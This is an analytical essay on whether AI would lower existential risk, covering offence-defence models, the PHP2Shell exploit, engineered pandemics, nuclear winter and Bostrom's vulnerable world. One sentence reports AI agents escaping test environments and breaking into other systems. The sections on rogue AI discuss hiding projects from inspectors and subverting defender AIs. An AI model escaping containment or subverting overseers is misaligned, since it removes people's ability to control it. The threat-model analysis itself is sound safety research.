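Aligned AI will outnumber rogue AI only if people learn to align AI before it becomes abundant. *Success without dignity* describes a hopeful case in which aligning AI of roughly human ability is cheap and easy, and aligned systems greatly outnumber misaligned ones. It also says alignment could be "fiendishly hard". Because a developer can run millions of copies of one model, a single mistake would affect many systems. If the owner of half the world's computing power got alignment wrong, half of the world's AI could be misaligned.

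In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith notes that humans could permanently lose all power even if no single AI conquered the world, with many misaligned systems of similar strength competing and cooperating with one another. But he also expects a world with such systems to have much better ways of detecting and containing bad behaviour by AI. Some of the help could come from specialised systems, or from systems that behave well only in certain settings, so not all the AI used for defence has to be fully aligned.

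Even if every AI system obeys its owner, resources may gradually shift to the most aggressive owners. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that states seeking more international influence will probably commission the most powerful AIs, and that states that don't put power first are likely to lose influence to those that do. The AI police would then enforce the wishes of whoever had pursued power hardest.

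If most of the strong systems are misaligned, rivalry between them might still give people some protection. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a superintelligence so strong that people can't punish it. In a single encounter, it always steals from them because stealing is cheaper than paying. If equally strong superintelligences exist nearby, people can flee to one of them, and the model assumes they leave for good after a theft. The local system then has a reason to skim, taking less so that people stay.

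Let $S$, $K$ and $F$ be what the system earns per period from stealing, from skimming, and after people have fled, and let $\delta$ be how much it values the next period relative to this one. Skimming pays better in the long run if

$$\delta \ge \frac{S-K}{S-F}$$

With payoffs of 10, 6 and 2, a system would skim if it valued the next period at least half as much as the present one. Skimming might keep people alive, but only if they have somewhere to flee to and the rivals don't collude. Even then, it may not prevent an existential catastrophe, since people who live indefinitely on what the machines leave them may have lost most of what their future could have been.

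### Who could build a rogue AI, and who would notice

*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* makes nearly the opposite forecast to Shulman's. It argues that if AGI that can improve itself spreads to many owners, they will be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does best by betraying the others. They play only once, so nobody can punish a betrayal later, and whoever hides, improves their AGI and attacks first probably wins. A later addition predicts that the first group to control AGI will therefore act to stop its spread, even at some risk.

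The disagreement is mostly about how much a hidden project could grow. In a world where all resources are already in use, a project with a billionth of them needs about 30 doublings to reach parity, each roughly doubling its electricity use and heat output. If inspectors can detect anything larger than a millionth of the total, they would catch the project after about ten doublings. Better software is easier to hide than more hardware, since a project could become much more capable on the same machines. Near technological maturity, when nearly every possible technology already exists, improving software would bring little further gain. So hiding works best in the early years, when there are also the fewest defenders.

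Some detection will probably always be necessary. A participant in the discussion of *Six thoughts on AI safety* argues that this is true whenever even a small fraction of AIs are misaligned.

It is already hard to track who has a capable model, because developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters. Anyone with suitable hardware can run and retrain these models, and nobody can recall them. The best open-weight models in December 2026 are Chinese and some months behind the strongest public ones, though the leading companies also have stronger models that they haven't released. If a lag of months lasted until the first aligned superintelligence, its owners would have only about that long to set up a worldwide defence before others could retrain something comparable. A longer lag would allow more time to build the defence, but it would also give more power to whoever was ahead.

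Falling costs widen the group further. If the cost of training a model to a given level of ability halved every year, a model that cost a billion dollars today would cost about a million in ten years, and thousands of companies, universities and criminal groups could afford it. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, points out that governments restrict the knowledge and materials needed for nuclear weapons and might try the same with AI, but that ever cheaper computing could make the restrictions ineffective. Cheaper training also helps the defenders. But if it led to a thousand times as many serious attempts, the defence would have to be a thousand times less likely to fail against each one to keep the risk the same.

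### Small attackers and large defenders

A commenter on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* raised a worry that remains despite Shulman's numbers. Every AGI after the first must either avoid catastrophic misalignment or be stopped by existing AGIs. Whether they can stop it depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning how many resources it takes to attack compared with defending against the attack. The commenter thought this might work out but did not find it very safe.

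In a simple model, a rogue AI's chance of taking over the world depends heavily on how likely it is to win each fight. The AI starts with one unit of resources out of a million and fights the defenders for one unit at a time until it has won or lost everything. If it wins each fight with probability $p$ above one half, its chance of taking over is very close to $1-(1-p)/p$.

| Chance that the rogue AI wins each fight | Chance that it takes everything |
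|---|---|
| 49% | effectively zero |
| 50% | one in a million |
| 51% | about 4% |
| 60% | about 33% |

If the rogue AI has even odds or worse in each fight, being outnumbered a million to one makes it about as harmless as Shulman claims. But if it has a slight edge in each fight, it takes over in 4% of cases despite being just as outnumbered.

The model's simplifications probably favour the attacker, since real defenders would concentrate their forces on a rogue AI once they had found it. The model also leaves out attacks that don't require winning resources from anyone, such as releasing an engineered pathogen. Whether defenders can beat that kind of attack depends on biology as much as on AI.

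### Recruiting the defenders

A rogue AI's surest way around the shortage of free resources would be to take control of the defenders. A full world contains an enormous number of machines, and an attack that subverted one might work on every identical copy. If it did, the attacker would control the many machines meant to stop it. AI agents from Anthropic and OpenAI have already got out of test environments and broken into other systems, as the companies disclosed in 2026. Defenders built by different developers would be less likely to share a weakness, but even well-designed institutions can have failures in common.

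Defenders can also fail without being attacked, because each assumes that another is keeping watch. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility when people do it, and AI police might be prone to it too. A trillion agents that each leave the checking to others could miss something that one responsible agent would have caught, so adding up the defenders overstates how safe they make the world. Putting a few agents in charge of the checking might solve this, but it would give a rogue AI good reason to try to subvert those agents first.

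## Could AI protect against pandemics, war and natural disasters?

Even if aligned AI kept every rogue system in check, the other dangers on Ord's list would still pose a risk of 8 or 9% per century, and ending the time of perils would require cutting that risk nearly a thousandfold. Shulman expects technology to achieve this and gives several reasons why risk should approach zero. Wealth and technology would make humanity immune to natural disasters, and cheap detection, barriers and sterilisation would do the same for biological threats. Neutral countries could survive a nuclear winter, cheap local production would let supply chains recover after a disruption, and settlements in space would survive a disaster on Earth.

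Shulman doesn't estimate the costs or failure rates of these defences. Most of them don't strictly need AI, but AI could supply the research, labour and wealth to build them quickly. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) mostly study how AI could cause human extinction, but they also note that safe AI could automate many preventive measures against other catastrophes. However, attackers can use AI too, and terrorists and hostile states, unlike volcanoes, study the defences and look for ways round them.

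### What happens when both sides grow stronger

Strategists usually express the offence-defence balance as a ratio. If an attacker has to spend $3 million to beat a defence that cost $1 million, the balance is 3:1 in the defender's favour. AI will probably multiply what both sides can do, which may change the ratio. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) worked out how it changes as both sides invest more.

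An attacker can go round a wall that covers half a border, so a wall that covers all of it is worth far more than twice as much. France didn't extend the Maginot Line along its Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and the German invasion plan in 1940 took advantage of the gap. Troops can work in a similar way. When both armies are small, the attacker can gather its forces at a weak point, and extra troops on both sides make the breakthrough bigger. Once the defender has enough troops to fill the whole front, there are no weak points left. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this shift from helping the attacker to helping the defender offensive-then-defensive scaling.

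Software follows the same pattern in their model. Suppose a system has $N$ flaws, and the attacker and defender search for them at random. If the attacker finds $A$ flaws and the defender finds $D$, the expected number that only the attacker knows about is

$$A \times \frac{N-D}{N}$$

If both sides put in equal effort, this number rises until each has found half the flaws, then falls. The table gives the figures for a system with 1,000 flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that the defender fixes every flaw it finds. The last column shows the result if the defender leaves a tenth of them unfixed.

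| Share of the flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use | Flaws the attacker can use if a tenth of the defender's finds go unfixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 10 |
| 10% | 90 | 91 |
| 50% | 250 | 275 |
| 90% | 90 | 171 |
| 99% | 10 | 108 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 101 |

Better tools for finding flaws help attackers at first and defenders later, as long as defenders fix what they find. If defenders leave a tenth of about 1,000 flaws open, attackers can still exploit those 100, however good the tools become.

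Some of the model's other simplifications also matter. With automated tools, both sides may find the same flaws, which would help the defender. But programmers keep adding new flaws, so the defender wins in the long run only by finding flaws faster than programmers add them. One flaw can be enough to break into a system, so a defender whose failure would be catastrophic has to get close to the bottom row.

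### Patches, attacks and cryptography

In early August 2026, the security firm Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to work out how an attacker could take over machines running PHP, a programming language used by around 70% of the world's websites (Pearlman 2026, *PHP2Shell*). A small group kept the flaws secret for about ten weeks while it prepared a fix, which changed about 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code. On 20 October, the day before the fix's release, reference numbers for the flaws began to appear on online forums. Calif then accidentally published a video of its own working attack.

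*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to exploit the flaws to 17 October, four days before the patches and three days before the forum leaks. The attackers had either heard about the flaws early or found them independently. Mass activity began shortly after the patches came out, while many servers were still running outdated versions of PHP.

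Website operators around the world took their services offline as a precaution. Popular AI's *PHP2Shell* (2026) points out that these shutdowns don't show that anyone had hacked the sites. But a week after the patches, Corvin's *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (2026) reported that attackers had compromised 24 firewalls, with targets in four countries. In December, Irei was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) whether the industry had faced a real emergency or had overreacted.

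The defenders used AI to find the flaws and test the repairs, and the web survived. They were held back by delays in fixing flaws, not in finding them. According to Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, a small team of maintainers had known about one of the bugs for two years. The last column of the table describes known flaws like this one that stay open. AI could shorten the delay by writing and testing patches in hours, although the owner of each server would still have to install them.

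Many organisations are slow to update their systems, and *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) examines the consequences. It accepts that defenders gain the advantage when overall investment is high, but points out that this result assumes companies will invest. If the attacker invests something and the defender nothing, the attacker wins.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses have always existed and lie in the underlying mathematics, so fixing them takes more than a patch. The companies told the US government about them, and *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they will not publish their methods. They say the weaknesses are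 not an immediate threat to the public. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to newer standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

This is close to the best case for defenders, who learned about the problem first and had a replacement ready. But they had it because cryptographers had spent years preparing for quantum computers, and the new standards happen to rest on different mathematics that doesn't share the weaknesses. Two companies found the weaknesses within months of each other, which is also worrying because a third might do the same and tell nobody. The joint statement warns that American laboratories are not the only ones. And if the weaknesses let somebody decrypt messages, replacing the cryptography won't protect those that an eavesdropper has already copied.

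Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, includes a large-scale compromise of computer security among the possible routes to catastrophe, since attackers could disable or take control of electric grids, banks, supply chains and even nuclear forces. A blackout alone probably wouldn't end civilisation, because people could repair the grid or run parts of it by hand. The greater danger is that the other defences also run on computers. An attacker who could switch off air filters, disease sensors and food factories could wait to do so until people depended on them.

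In software, defenders have at least a plausible route to lasting safety. AI might eventually rewrite important programs and prove mathematically that they do what their designers specified, which would remove whole classes of flaws at once instead of finding them one at a time. This would take a great deal of computing and testing, and it wouldn't help if the specification were wrong or somebody tricked an employee into handing over a password.

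### Engineered pandemics

Pathogens are harder to defend against than software attacks. A developer can copy a patch to millions of machines in a day at almost no cost, but a disease keeps spreading while people design, test and manufacture a vaccine and give it to billions of others, some of whom will refuse it.

Having more and better AI than attackers may not be enough to protect defenders. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that even a very capable protein predictor may not easily find cures for toxic agents that someone developed with a somewhat weaker model. The problem would be worst near a performance ceiling, where defenders could no longer count on having better models than attackers.

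The PHP case shows that AI can find weaknesses that people have missed for years, and that fixing them can take much longer than finding them. It doesn't show that AI makes a deadly pathogen easy to produce, because a biological attack, unlike a software attack, takes materials, laboratory skill and testing as well as a computer.

The evidence on AI and biological attacks is thinner than the evidence on cyberattacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, also thinks attack is easier than defence in biology, though *You don't understand the offense-defense balance* quotes him as saying that future technology could conceivably shift the balance towards defence. These are judgements about the balance and don't measure how much AI helps either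 side. Cybersecurity researchers can observe real attacks every day. In biology, researchers can test whether AI helps novices with particular laboratory tasks, but nobody can ethically run a trial of a whole attack or release a dangerous germ to test a city's defences.

To meet the standard for existential security, defences would have to cut the risk from engineered pandemics more than three-hundredfold. In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, imagines a world in 2042 that has already stopped two potential pandemics early through wastewater monitoring and analysis of social media. A third gets further, but a day after scientists sequence the virus, people can update their pocket air testers to detect it, and instructions for making a vaccine should follow within weeks. In the meantime, filters and ventilation clean the indoor air. Sixty per cent of people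 follow advice to wear a mask when the tester finds the virus and to stay at home if they are infected, and after two months the outbreak is over.

A simple calculation shows how much work the filters have to do. An outbreak shrinks if each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. Suppose each would normally infect $R_0$ others, clean air prevents a fraction $f$ of those infections, and a fraction $c$ of people follow the advice so well that they infect nobody. The outbreak shrinks if

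$$R_0\,(1-f)(1-c) < 1$$

With $c$ at 60%, the filters have to prevent about 17% of infections for a disease like the original strain of Covid ($R_0$ of about 3) and 83% for one as contagious as measles ($R_0$ of about 15). If only 30% of people cooperate, the figures rise to about 52% and 90%.

Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens to future work, but their analysis suggests why physical barriers are promising. Defenders gain the advantage when they can cover every point of attack. They can't stockpile a vaccine against every possible pathogen, because an attacker can always design another. But a pathogen has to reach people through air, water, food, surfaces or insects, and there are few enough routes that defenders could cover them all. A good filter or a germ-killing ultraviolet lamp works even against airborne germs that nobody has seen before.

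If cleaning indoor air cost $500 a person, doing it for everyone would cost about $4 trillion, or 3 to 4% of the world's yearly output, plus maintenance. A richer world could easily afford that. AI could design cheaper equipment and robots could install it, though equipping most of the world's buildings would still take years.

Filters do little against diseases that spread through food or insects, and sensors might miss a pathogen that spreads before anyone falls ill. Layering the defences helps. If early detection, clean air and vaccines would each stop six out of seven otherwise catastrophic outbreaks, and failed independently, all three would fail only once in 343 times, which is just enough to meet the target. But an intelligent attacker will look for a pathogen that gets past all three. If one attack in fifty could do so, the risk would fall only about 44-fold, from 1 in 30 to roughly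 1 in 1,300, and a tenfold rise in the number of attacks would cancel most of that improvement.

Extinction is less likely than these figures suggest, because a few thousand people in sealed refuges with filtered air might outlast a pandemic that killed nearly everyone else. But rebuilding from so few would be hard. A refuge only helps if its inhabitants are inside before the disease reaches them, so some people would have to live there all the time.

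Defences can also make an attack more attractive. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance* describes a hypothetical country that has never used its highly contagious biological weapon because the disease might spread back to its own people. If a neighbour builds impenetrable walls for other reasons, the disease can no longer spread back, and the country is freer to attack. A state that secretly vaccinated its own citizens would be in a similar position. Clean air, detection and vaccines are therefore safest if every country has them.

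### Nuclear war and nuclear winter

Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000 per century, so a tenfold cut would lower it to 1 in 10,000. People could try to reduce the risk by preventing wars through treaties, intercepting the missiles or surviving the war.

Interception doesn't get easier as both sides grow. In a standard model that Garfinkel and Dafoe take from the missile-defence literature, the expected number of missiles that hit is

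$$Q \times A \times (1-P)^{D/A}$$

Here $A$ is the number of attacking missiles, $D$ is the number of interceptors, $P$ is the chance that an interceptor destroys its target, and $Q$ is the chance that a missile hits if nothing stops it. Suppose $Q$ is 1 and $P$ is 0.9. If an enemy launches 1,000 missiles and the defender fires one interceptor at each, about 100 get through. With two interceptors per missile, about 10 get through, and with four, the expected number is 0.1. But if both sides double their arsenals, twice as many missiles get through. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that defenders could fill the sky with interceptors as they could fill a front with troops, because the interceptors would get in one another's way.

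A missile shield that worked could start a war. A country that felt safe behind one might be tempted to strike first, and its rival might build more warheads or attack before the shield was ready. Nielsen notes that the effect depends partly on the order of invention. A world that developed a shield before many countries had intercontinental missiles would be safer than one that developed it afterwards.

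Surviving a nuclear war looks more promising. Nuclear winter would follow if soot from burning cities rose high into the atmosphere and blocked enough sunlight to ruin harvests for years. Countries far from the fighting could escape the blasts but still starve. Shulman argues that advanced technology would make neutral countries immune to nuclear winter.

Factories can make food without sunlight by using electricity to split hydrogen from water, growing certain bacteria on the hydrogen, and turning the bacteria into edible protein. A person needs about 100 watts of food energy. If a fifth of the electricity ended up as food, feeding eight billion people would take about 4 terawatts, somewhat more than the world's electricity supply today. A neutral country of five million people would need only about 2.5 gigawatts, roughly the output of two or three large nuclear reactors. With a hundred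 times today's electricity supply, the world could feed everyone using about 1% of it.

Keeping people alive would not be enough if they lost the ability to repair their machines. Modern factories depend on parts from all over the world, and a war could cut off the supply. Shulman expects small local factories to make most goods, which would make industry easier to copy, as information is. Survivors with the designs, a few general-purpose machines and some AI systems could then rebuild what they had lost. Today, though, only a few companies can make the most advanced computer chips.

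These defences have to exist before the war, and no government or company gains much from paying for them in a normal year. The warring states might also attack neutral countries to stop them from dominating the world afterwards. Even so, a modest investment by a few well-placed countries could plausibly cut the risk of extinction from today's arsenals by a factor of ten or more. It would do less to prevent a brutal dictatorship from taking over after the war, which could also be an existential catastrophe.

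### Asteroids and supervolcanoes

Natural risks are small. Critch and Krueger make a deliberately crude estimate from humanity's survival of natural risks over the past 100 centuries. Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of something that hasn't happened yet, gives (0 + 1)/(100 + 2), or just under 1%, for the next century. They treat this as an upper limit. Using the roughly 3,000 centuries our species has existed lowers the estimate to about 0.03%. Ord puts all natural risks at about 0.01%, nearly all of it from supervolcanoes, and asteroids and comets at only about one in a million. Reaching Shulman's one in a million for all dangers together would therefore depend mostly on reducing the danger from supervolcanoes.

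Asteroids are the easier problem. Astronomers have already found most of the large ones that pass near Earth, and in 2022 NASA changed the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it. AI could search telescope images for the rest and design missions to deflect any that threaten Earth. We would have less warning of comets from the outer Solar System. Sagan pointed out in the 1990s that deflection technology could also be used as a weapon, to push an asteroid towards Earth. Asteroids on a collision course are so rare that a careless deflection programme could add more risk than it removed.

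Nobody knows how to prevent a supervolcano from erupting. Like a nuclear winter, an eruption would threaten humanity as a whole mainly by dimming the sun for years, in this case with sulphur particles in the upper atmosphere. A single investment in food factories would therefore help after an eruption, an asteroid impact or a nuclear war. People with only stone tools survived the huge eruption of Toba, in Indonesia, about 74,000 years ago.

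Shulman's optimism is most convincing for natural disasters. They don't adapt to defences, so extra layers of protection work as intended. The remaining difficulty is keeping the factories and stores in working order through thousands of years without a disaster.

### Building the defences first

Since many defences take years to build, some people want to develop them before the corresponding weapons. Buterin's version is called d/acc, short for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. It means speeding up technology, but favouring technology that protects people and doesn't give more power to a central authority. Buterin argues that central authorities are often a source of risk themselves, citing the World Health Organization, which took years to acknowledge that Covid is airborne.

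Bostrom's earlier idea of differential technological development is broader and doesn't require decentralisation. The preprint *Differential technology development* distinguishes four kinds of technology. One kind increases risk, and people should delay it where possible. The other three reduce risk by making a dangerous technology safer, defending against it or replacing it. To reduce pandemic risk, companies that sell DNA could screen their orders, governments could install air filters, and scientists could use computer simulations in place of some dangerous experiments.

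This would be pointless if technology never shifted the balance between attack and defence. Some argue that it rarely does, because death rates in war show no clear long-run trend despite centuries of new weapons. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* replies that deaths in conflict don't measure the balance. Fewer people might die because defence had become easier, or because attack had become so devastating that nobody dared to start a war. A steady average is also weak evidence about the chance of a rare event that kills everyone.

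It is often hard to tell which technologies are defensive. Tools that find flaws in software help both attackers and defenders, and missile shields and border walls can backfire. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance* concludes that people rely too much on inventing defences and too little on alliances, investigation and diplomacy. That seems right for rivalry between great powers but less convincing for lone terrorists, whom nobody can reliably deter or negotiate with. Clean air protects people from their attacks even when diplomacy fails. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests that "offence-defence balance" has so many meanings that deciding who is ahead may not be useful, but that people should try to push the balance towards defence anyway.

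Markets also tend to supply too little safety, because a company that pays for an air-cleaning system protects many people who aren't its customers. Nielsen doesn't expect markets to fix this alone and asks what kinds of institution would supply more safety. Governments could pay for it, as they do for armies.

The objection Buterin takes most seriously is that if AGI is three years away and superintelligence another three, nobody will have finished the air filters, vaccine factories and secure software before AI makes attacks much easier. He would therefore add ways to slow AI down. One is to make people liable for the harm their AI does. Owners of equipment that an AI hacks and uses would also be liable, which would encourage them to secure it. A stronger measure would be the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Large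 AI chips could contain a component that stops them from running unless three international bodies sign an authorisation every week. Buterin thinks a year of emergency effort could easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work.

A pause of a year or two would be enough to patch a lot of software and sequence a lot of pathogens. It is much less likely to be enough to clean the air in most of the world's buildings, which defence against engineered pandemics seems to require. Governments would have to start that work before the emergency, and they could start now with existing technology.

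## Would AI bring new dangers faster than protection?

Clean air and food factories protect people against known dangers, but a large part of the risk on Ord's list comes from unforeseen human activity. AI that speeds up invention would also speed up the invention of weapons, so Thorstad's worry that more powerful technology will bring more risk applies especially to AI.

### The urn of inventions

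Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and a technology can't be uninvented once it has been drawn.

Humanity was lucky that a nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom imagines that Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had instead found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Governments could close physics departments and confiscate glass, but students would rediscover the method, and somebody would use it.

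According to the vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless humanity leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition", which is roughly the world as it is now. Police can't reliably stop a small group from doing something that nearly everybody condemns, and states can't reliably solve global problems when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them too.

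The glass-and-battery bomb is a "Type-1" vulnerability, in which mass destruction becomes too easy. Suppose one person in ten million, or about 800 people, would destroy the world if they could. If only one person in a million has the necessary skill, and skill is unrelated to motive, the chance that at least one of the 800 has it is about 0.08%. If AI assistance lets one person in a thousand do it, the chance rises to about 55%. A more destructive weapon can be harder to make and still be a Type-1 vulnerability. Bostrom thinks most cities might survive if five semi-skilled people could build a small atomic bomb in a year. If the same team could make a pathogen that kills billions, civilisation would probably fall within a few years.

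In a "Type-2a" vulnerability, powerful states have strong reasons to do something devastating. During the Cold War, submarines helped keep the peace because neither side could destroy them all in a surprise attack, so whoever struck first could expect retaliation. A technology that made submarines easy to track might have convinced each side that it had to strike before the other did. AI could conceivably make submarines easy to track by picking faint signals out of ocean sensor data.

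A "Type-2b" vulnerability comes from many small harms that add up. If the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, ordinary driving and farming might have warmed the world by 15 or 20 degrees, even though no single person's emissions would have mattered.

"Type-0" vulnerabilities are accidents that nobody foresaw. In 1954, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the reaction. Fortunately, earlier scientists were right when they calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom's purest example is a physics experiment that unexpectedly converts the planet into another form of matter. Better cooperation would do little to prevent these accidents, since by definition even well-coordinated people would have gone ahead.

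Bostrom considers four remedies and puts most hope in two, much more effective preventive policing and global governance.

Bostrom leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The hypothesis is about civilizational devastation, which Bostrom defines as an event that kills at least 15% of the world's people or halves world output for more than a decade. Humanity could recover from that, so the hypothesis could be true while existential risk stayed low. Only a stronger version, about existential catastrophe, would imply a longer time of perils.

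The vulnerability created by an easy-to-make weapon can also end, once people can afford a defence that keeps the damage tolerable. If no defence is possible, the world stays vulnerable permanently. Much of the risk therefore depends on how long the defence takes to follow the weapon, and AI could shorten or lengthen that time.

### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI will probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. They estimate that the research effort AI could supply grows about 25-fold a year, because each year developers have about 2.5 times as much computing power for running models and need about a tenth as much of it for a given level of ability. Once AI's total research effort matches that of humans, the combined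 effort would grow at closer to AI's rate.

They calculate that compressing a century of progress into a decade takes roughly a 600-fold rise in research effort, allowing for ideas becoming harder to find and researchers duplicating one another's work. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment as well. Their conservative scenario, in which training runs have stopped growing, still gives a ten-million-fold rise in the decade after AI matches humans. That margin is large enough to allow for big errors in the growth rates. The argument depends much more on whether AI can do nearly all the thinking that research requires, and on whether physical experiments would hold back most fields or only some.

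Institutions would not speed up to match. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times faster while people still think at their normal speed. Less than a year passes between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first atomic test, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the crisis, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

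Treaties take even longer. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after Hiroshima. If invention were ten times faster, a delay that long would bring 230 years' worth of new technology. AI advisers could help governments decide faster, but MacAskill and Moorhouse expect some of the dangers to arrive before AI good enough to deal with them. Their examples include armed drones the size of insects, small enough that one for every person on Earth could fit in a large aircraft hangar, and nuclear arsenals many times larger than today's, which automated industry could build cheaply.

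The speed-up would also be uneven. Fields that rely on reasoning and simulation, such as computer science and computational biology, would gain most, while drug development would gain less because trials on people take time. For example, if a weapon needed 30 years of research at today's pace, and the defence against it needed 15 years of research and 15 of construction, both would be ready in the same year. If research became ten times faster but construction didn't, the weapon would arrive after 3 years and the defence after 16.5, leaving the world exposed for 13.5 years. If robots also made construction ten times faster, both would be ready after 3 years.

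MacAskill and Moorhouse expect robots to speed up construction, with industrial output doubling every few years or even months. They think such fast progress would significantly raise the annual risk of global catastrophe for many years, but they don't claim it would be worse overall than slow progress. The total risk could still fall if there were fewer dangerous years.

### Getting through faster

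Trammell and Aschenbrenner make this argument formally. Suppose that the hazard at any moment depends only on the level of technology, $A$, and write $\delta(A)$ for the yearly hazard at that level. The cumulative hazard between today's technology, $A_0$, and some safer level, $A_1$, is

$$\int_{A_0}^{A_1} \frac{\delta(A)}{\dot{A}}\,dA$$

where $\dot{A}$ is the speed of progress. Doubling the speed halves the time that humanity spends at each level, and so halves the total. Stopping would be the worst choice, because humanity would face today's hazard every year until a catastrophe happened. As *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk (2023)* explains, faster growth can be worthwhile even if it makes each year more dangerous, because there are fewer years of danger.

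This changes if inventing is itself dangerous, as when an experiment might go wrong or institutions can't keep up. Suppose this second hazard is $k(A)\dot{A}^{\zeta}$ per year, which has the same form as the step hazard in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* when $\zeta$ is 1. Its total over the whole rise in $A$ is proportional to $\dot{A}^{\zeta-1}$, so faster progress increases it if $\zeta$ is greater than 1.

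The table uses made-up figures to show the chance of a catastrophe before humanity reaches safety. At today's pace, reaching safety takes a century, over which the hazard from existing technology totals 0.10 and the hazard from inventing new technology totals 0.05.

| Pace of progress | Danger of inventing rises in proportion to speed ($\zeta=1$) | Rises with speed to the power 1.5 | Rises with speed squared |
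|---|---|---|---|
| Half of today's | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| Today's | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| Twice today's | 10% | 11% | 14% |
| Ten times today's | 6% | 15% | 40% |

Slowing down is worse in every column, which fits Trammell and Aschenbrenner's conclusion that the growth rate with the least risk is typically positive and may easily be high. But the tenfold speed-up that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect cuts the risk by more than half in one column and nearly triples it in another. Nobody has measured $\zeta$, though the missile crisis example suggests that it is above 1 when people have to respond to inventions in a hurry.

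The forum post *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* raises a related objection, that speeding through the danger probably stops making sense if the risk peaks high enough, as it may with AI. In the pure version of the model, however, a high peak is no reason to slow down, because going twice as fast still halves the time spent at the peak. The objection works only if hurrying raises the peak. The post also suggests flattening the peak by spending more on safety without changing growth, which would be better than either hurrying or stopping.

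Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result is also about acceleration that speeds up every sector equally. AI would probably speed up simulation much more than vaccine trials and construction, so their result doesn't settle whether AI would make the climb safer.

### What technological maturity would end

The argument for speed works only if technological progress leads to a safe state. If the number of possible technologies is limited, humanity will eventually discover nearly all of them and reach technological maturity. After that, there could be few dangerous surprises left, and no rival could gain a sudden advantage from an invention that nobody else had thought of.

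Suppose that maturity is ten centuries' worth of progress away, and that each century's worth carries a 5% chance of an invention that destroys humanity. Humanity then has about a 60% chance of reaching maturity at any speed, but the speed determines who faces the danger. At today's pace, each of the ten centuries faces a 5% risk. At ten times the pace, our own century faces the entire risk of about 40%. If the risk after the time of perils is 0.01% per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth adds about 32 centuries to humanity's expected future in the slow case and 400 in the fast one. So if AI compresses progress, what people do now matters far more, even though humanity's overall chance of survival is the same.

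Technological maturity would end the time of perils only if the finished set of technologies favoured protection. There would be no new inventions, but people would still know how to make every existing weapon. If one of those weapons had no good defence, the world would be in Bostrom's permanently vulnerable state.

How soon maturity would come is also uncertain. The number of basic techniques may be limited, but people can combine them in practically endless ways, so there might always be new pathogens to create, for example. If ideas become harder to find, as MacAskill and Moorhouse assume, progress might also be much slower near the end than at the start.

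### Would richer people buy safety?

Economists have a second reason to expect a fall in risk, which doesn't depend on running out of inventions. In the 2020 version of the growth paper, Aschenbrenner divides the economy into a sector that makes consumption goods, $C$, and one that makes safety goods, $H$. The hazard is

$$\delta_t = \bar{\delta}\, C_t^{\epsilon}\, H_t^{-\beta}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is how strongly consumption raises the hazard, and $\beta$ is how strongly safety goods lower it. As people get richer, another unit of consumption adds less to their lives, and they have more to lose by dying. Suppose that well-being is $1 - 1/C$, where $C$ is consumption as a multiple of bare subsistence. People at ten times subsistence would accept up to a 5% risk of death to double their consumption. At a hundred times subsistence, they would accept only about 0.5%. A society with these preferences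 moves more and more of its work into safety as it gets richer.

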